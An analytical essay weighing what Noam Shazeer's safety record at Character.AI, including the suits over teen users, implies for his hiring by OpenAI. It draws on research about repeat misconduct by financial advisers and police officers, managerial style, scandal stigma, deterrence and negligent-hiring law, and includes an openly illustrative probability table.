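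The failures after August 2024 could mean that Shazeer left behind a design his successors could not easily make safe, or that any company offering this product to teenagers would have run into trouble, whoever was in charge. If the second explanation is right, the record is better evidence about companion chatbots than about him. Regulators outside the United States were also investigating the company when it sold the app, according to The News International. Their findings might help show which explanation is more accurate.

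### Whether misconduct predicts more misconduct

American financial advisers have public disciplinary records, so researchers can check whether advisers with bad records go on to do worse than their colleagues. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed all 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counted six of the 23 kinds of entry in the records as misconduct, including criminal offences, final rulings by regulators, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award. About 7% of advisers had at least one of these.

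In an average year, 0.6% of advisers added a new offence. For those who already had a record, the risk was 2.4 percentage points higher than for colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year. Egan and colleagues describe this as five times the average risk. The chance of another offence fell slowly, from 11% in the first year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth. The 11% figure may be too high, because a single scandal can produce entries in more than one calendar year.

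Unproved claims, like those against Shazeer, can carry some information. The study of advisers counted settled complaints as misconduct, although people often settle without admitting fault, and the resulting records still predicted later offences. It left out pending complaints because nobody had yet decided who was to blame, but found that advisers with a pending complaint were more likely to have committed misconduct than advisers with no complaint. The claims against Shazeer are probably less informative, because a client usually complains about an adviser's own dealings, whereas the families sued over a product that many people had built.

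A bad safety record is also less informative when many people have one. Egan and colleagues note that more than half of American doctors face a malpractice claim at some point, so a single claim is weak evidence about a doctor. Misconduct by financial advisers is far more concentrated. AI may be becoming more like medicine, since OpenAI faces lawsuits similar to those against Character.AI. If the heads of almost all popular chatbot companies are sued, the lawsuits won't distinguish Shazeer. But how long he went without adding a suicide warning still might, if his rivals added one sooner.

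Some police departments knowingly hire officers whom another department has fired. In *The Wandering Officer*, Grunwald and Rappaport studied 98,000 full-time officers in Florida over thirty years. Officers fired from their last job were fired from their next one 18.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for experienced officers who had never been fired and 10.5% for new recruits. The previously fired officers also received almost twice as many complaints about their moral character as the never-fired experienced officers.

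Grunwald and Rappaport concluded that the most likely explanation was that these officers behaved worse, not that supervisors watched them more closely. They looked separately at complaints opened by a state agency that did not employ the officers, and those with a past dismissal still had about twice as many. The gap also appeared in small departments, which have fewer resources for monitoring anyone. It narrowed after an officer's first three years in the job but did not disappear.

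Unlike the officers, Shazeer is not known to have been dismissed, which would reflect an employer's own judgement. The officers also returned to the same work with the same powers, while he has moved from running a company to research. Even among the officers, more than 80% were not dismissed from their next job.

Shazeer's case is closer to that of officers who had lost a job earlier in their careers but had since held another and left it by choice. Their next department fired 14.7% of them, so the job in between had improved their odds, but they were still riskier hires than officers with clean histories. Shazeer spent 22 months at Google between Character.AI and OpenAI and left by choice. By analogy, his time there should reassure an employer a little, but that job was also mainly technical and may never have tested his judgement about children.

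### Whether managers take their habits with them

Neither study is about people who run companies, but *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) looked for habits that senior managers carry from one company to the next. It tracked about 500 managers across some 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999, all of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. Bertrand and Schoar estimated how much a firm would normally borrow, spend or acquire, given its size, its own history and the year, then checked whether the remaining differences followed particular managers.

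Managers often followed similar policies at their next firm. Knowing who the managers were explained, on average, about four percentage points more of the variation in firms' policies, and 11 points more for the number of acquisitions. When a manager's first firm had borrowed 1% more than expected, the second typically borrowed about half a per cent more than expected. The changes mostly came after the manager arrived, which suggests that the board had not already begun them. But Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to show that managers caused the changes, because firms don't choose managers at random. A board that wants to expand may hire someone known for buying companies.

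If safety worked the same way, a chief executive who launched early at one company would tend to do so at the next, but later research gives good reason to doubt the original finding. In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to repeat the study and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked and repeated the analysis. The invented careers produced evidence of "style" about as strong as the real ones, so the method may find patterns where none exist.

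*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that when a chief executive left for reasons unconnected with the firm's policies, such as death, those policies changed no more than usual. They changed more after other departures, apparently because boards chose successors to take the firm in a new direction. The paper found no sign that managers carried their styles from one employer to another.

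None of these researchers measured safety, and few people move from chief executive to research scientist. Still, the results suggest that an employer's wishes matter more than a newcomer's habits. The studies of advisers and police officers are therefore better grounds for fearing that Shazeer will repeat his mistakes than the idea that he has a fixed management style. If Fee and colleagues are right, how OpenAI treats teenagers will depend more on Altman and the board than on what Shazeer brings with him.

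### What outsiders can infer about the employer

Egan and colleagues found that financial advisers with misconduct records tended to move to firms that already employed more advisers with such records, and that these firms were less likely to fire advisers for new misconduct. Advisers were also more than twice as likely to commit misconduct if their firm's executives had records of it. But these patterns come from comparing thousands of firms and hires, and a single appointment cannot show that OpenAI has a habit of overlooking bad records. OpenAI also had an obvious reason, unrelated to Character.AI, to want Shazeer.

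An employer may tolerate a bad association without approving of what caused it. *Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets* reports that people who had worked under managers involved in scandals tended to move to organisations with similar scandals in their past. In its experiments, this seemed to be because some organisations minded the stigma less, not because they liked misconduct. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over suicides, so it may have had less to lose from Shazeer's history than a lab without such lawsuits.

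Outsiders can also unfairly hold a company's misconduct against its former employees. *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?* (Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim, 2017) used a recruitment firm's data on 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Some had left a company before it committed financial misconduct, and nobody had implicated them, yet their new employers paid them less than similar executives. Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on the Misconduct Penalty* puts the gap at 4.6% overall. InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* puts it at 10% for finance executives and quotes Groysberg calling such people "innocent bystanders". These figures leave out candidates whom recruiters never considered. The Week's *Executives at scandal-stained companies get paid less* reports that some hiring managers would not even meet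 people from such companies.

Groysberg and colleagues suggest that employers sometimes exploit the stigma without believing in it. An employer that investigates a candidate and finds him innocent can offer him less, because competitors who don't know he is innocent may still avoid him. Shazeer's situation was nearly the reverse, since he had run the company in question but was still highly sought after. His pay at OpenAI is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether his history lowered it.

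Someone linked to a firm accused of wrongdoing can damage another organisation's reputation, though this seems uncommon. Kang (2008), in *Director interlocks and spillover effects of reputational penalties from financial reporting fraud*, looked at 244 firms that shared a director with one of 30 firms accused of fraud. Of the 244, 45 (18%) suffered a significant penalty, measured by share price. An accusation was enough to cause it. The directors in Kang's study held both positions at once, whereas Shazeer had left Character.AI almost two years before he joined OpenAI.

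Staff appear to care about what their own employer has done. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes research by Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe on 735 large American firms between 2013 and 2020. When regulators imposed penalties equal to 5% of a firm's annual revenue, staff turnover rose by 3.9%, and the people who left tended to join competitors with cleaner records. Anyone judging OpenAI could likewise look first at its own conduct. The lawsuits that eight states filed in October, which Bernard and Hendrix compare to earlier claims against Meta, concern what ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. These claims are also unproved, but they are more direct evidence about OpenAI than Shazeer's years at another company.

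### How much depends on his power at OpenAI

A bad safety record is dangerous only if the new job gives the person a chance to repeat the same conduct. A calculation with invented numbers can show how the record and the opportunity combine. None of the numbers is an estimate about Shazeer.

Suppose that 10% of technology leaders are reckless, meaning that they would release a product they had good reason to think unsafe. Suppose also that half of the reckless leaders end up with a record like Shazeer's, as do 10% of the careful ones, through bad luck or unfounded lawsuits. Out of 1,000 leaders, 50 of the 100 reckless ones and 90 of the 900 careful ones would have such a record. So 50 of the 140 leaders with the record, or about 36%, would be reckless.

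The record more than triples the estimated chance that a leader is reckless, from 10% to 36%, but he is still more likely to be careful. If there is a 10% chance that his new job will give him authority over products, the chance that he is both reckless and able to act on it is 10% of 36%, or 3.6%, compared with 1% without the record. If the chance of authority is 50%, the record raises the risk from 5% to 18%.

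| Invented assumption about the record | Chance that the leader is reckless | Risk with a 10% chance of authority | Risk with a 50% chance of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common among reckless and careful leaders | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Twice as likely among the reckless | 18% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Five times as likely among the reckless | 36% | 3.6% | 18% |

People who disagree about Shazeer may be making the assumptions in different rows of this table. Someone who thinks lawyers will sue any successful chatbot company should choose the first or second row. Someone struck by the two years without a suicide warning might choose the third. Egan and colleagues compared the risk of a new offence among advisers with a record to the average risk. The nearest equivalent in the example is 36% divided by 10%, or 3.6, rather than the factor of five.

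The alternative candidates matter too. In the example, a leader who has run a popular chatbot without acquiring such a record has only about a 6% chance of being reckless. But most leading researchers have never run a consumer company, so they have had no opportunity to acquire one. Its absence therefore doesn't lower the estimate for them from 10%.

Reducing the chance of authority from 50% to 10% would lower the risk from 18% to 3.6%. Clearing the leader's name but leaving him a 50% chance of authority would lower it only to 5%. An employer can decide what a new hire will be in charge of, even though it can't change what he did in 2023. By all accounts, OpenAI hired Shazeer to lead research on model architectures, which puts him closer to the 10% case.

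The calculation treats authority as all or nothing, although a famous scientist can influence a release just by giving advice. It also treats recklessness and authority as unrelated, although a company in a hurry might promote people who are impatient with safety checks. But other people at OpenAI could stop an unsafe release, so the chance that anyone would be hurt is lower than the risks in the table.

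### Whether rewarding such careers weakens deterrence

Harrison Dupré's complaint that Shazeer kept being rewarded raises a separate concern about deterrence. When a founder runs a chatbot without basic protections, makes a fortune and then moves between the world's leading labs, other founders may decide that protections are not worth the delay. This argument holds only if people fear for their careers and the penalties fall mainly on those who were careless.

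Employers can sometimes tell failure from bad luck. Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2018) traced the careers of 1,948 people in asset management. Top managers whose funds closed after persistently poor results lost an average of $664,000 a year in pay, but those whose funds closed after normal results suffered no lasting loss. Investment returns are easy to compare, but employers would find it much harder to compare how carefully two founders had protected children, because companies rarely publish the options they considered and rejected.

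The evidence about company directors is mixed. *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2007) found that when shareholders sued a company for fraud, its outside directors generally kept their seats there but lost seats at other companies. *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay* (Ertimur and Maber, 2012) found that after a scandal over backdated stock options, directors were penalized at the companies involved but not elsewhere, which left it doubtful whether the penalties were large enough to make directors more careful.

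About half of financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, and 44% of those find another in the industry within a year. Egan and colleagues conclude that this rehiring partly undoes the discipline. The advisers still face some penalty, because they usually move to less desirable firms that pay less. Joining OpenAI isn't much of a step down for Shazeer, so his example probably deters others less than a typical adviser's does.

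OpenAI might not have deterred many people by turning Shazeer down. The Google deal had made him rich two months before Garcia sued. A founder hoping for that kind of payout will not worry much that one lab might reject him two years later. A lawsuit like Kentucky's, which seeks penalties from Shazeer himself, is a more serious threat because it could take some of that money.

Shazeer could also have easily gotten around a refusal by OpenAI alone, since Google already employed him and other labs would probably have wanted him. OpenAI alone would have been worse off for not hiring him, while any benefit from greater caution would have gone to the public. The labs could avoid this problem by agreeing not to hire people with such records, but that might break competition law.

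Punishing people too readily can also weaken deterrence. People take care because they expect careless people to fare worse. If an unproved lawsuit could end a career, careful founders would have nearly as much to fear as careless ones and less reason to spend money on safeguards. Employers can make this mistake, as they did with the innocent executives in Groysberg and colleagues' study.

A narrower penalty would be to let someone in Shazeer's position do research but give him no authority over products until he had explained why the safeguards were missing. This might worry founders who enjoy running companies, but it would be a mild punishment for Shazeer, who said under oath that he wanted to return to basic research anyway. The complaint about rewards describes his career fairly, but remedies from courts and regulators have the best chance of changing other founders' behaviour.

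### Negligent hiring and what OpenAI could disclose

Under American law, an employer that ignores a new hire's dangerous record can be liable for negligent hiring. The details vary by state, but generally the employer must have known that the person was unfit for the job, or would have learned it from a reasonable check, and that unfitness must have led to an injury. This liability is for the employer's own bad choice, unlike the more familiar liability for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work.

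The unfitness has to be relevant to the job. Grunwald and Rappaport describe the case of Tim Loehmann, a police officer in Independence, Ohio, who a supervisor judged could not make good decisions under stress. Cleveland's police department later hired Loehmann without reviewing the personnel file that recorded this weakness, and he shot and killed Tamir Rice, who was 12. The weakness was dangerous because Cleveland had given him a gun and sent him on patrol. It would have mattered far less in a record-keeping job.

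A plaintiff who accused OpenAI of negligently hiring Shazeer could easily show that the company knew about the lawsuits. The plaintiff would also have to prove that he was unfit for his particular job, a question the settlements did not decide, and that something he did in that job caused an injury. Someone harmed by ChatGPT could much more easily sue over the product itself. No negligent hiring claim about Shazeer is publicly known, and his research role makes a successful one unlikely.

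OpenAI therefore has little legal reason to explain its decision. It could still confirm that it questioned Shazeer about safeguards, and name the team responsible, without repeating answers that might become evidence in Kentucky's case. This would show that it took the matter seriously, but not that its conclusion was right.

A statement about Shazeer's authority would be more useful. OpenAI could disclose whether he has a vote on releasing models, whether he can change or waive the rules for teenage users, and who can overrule him. It could also promise to announce any change, since a research job can gain authority over time. Employees who saw the company break that promise could then report a specific violation.
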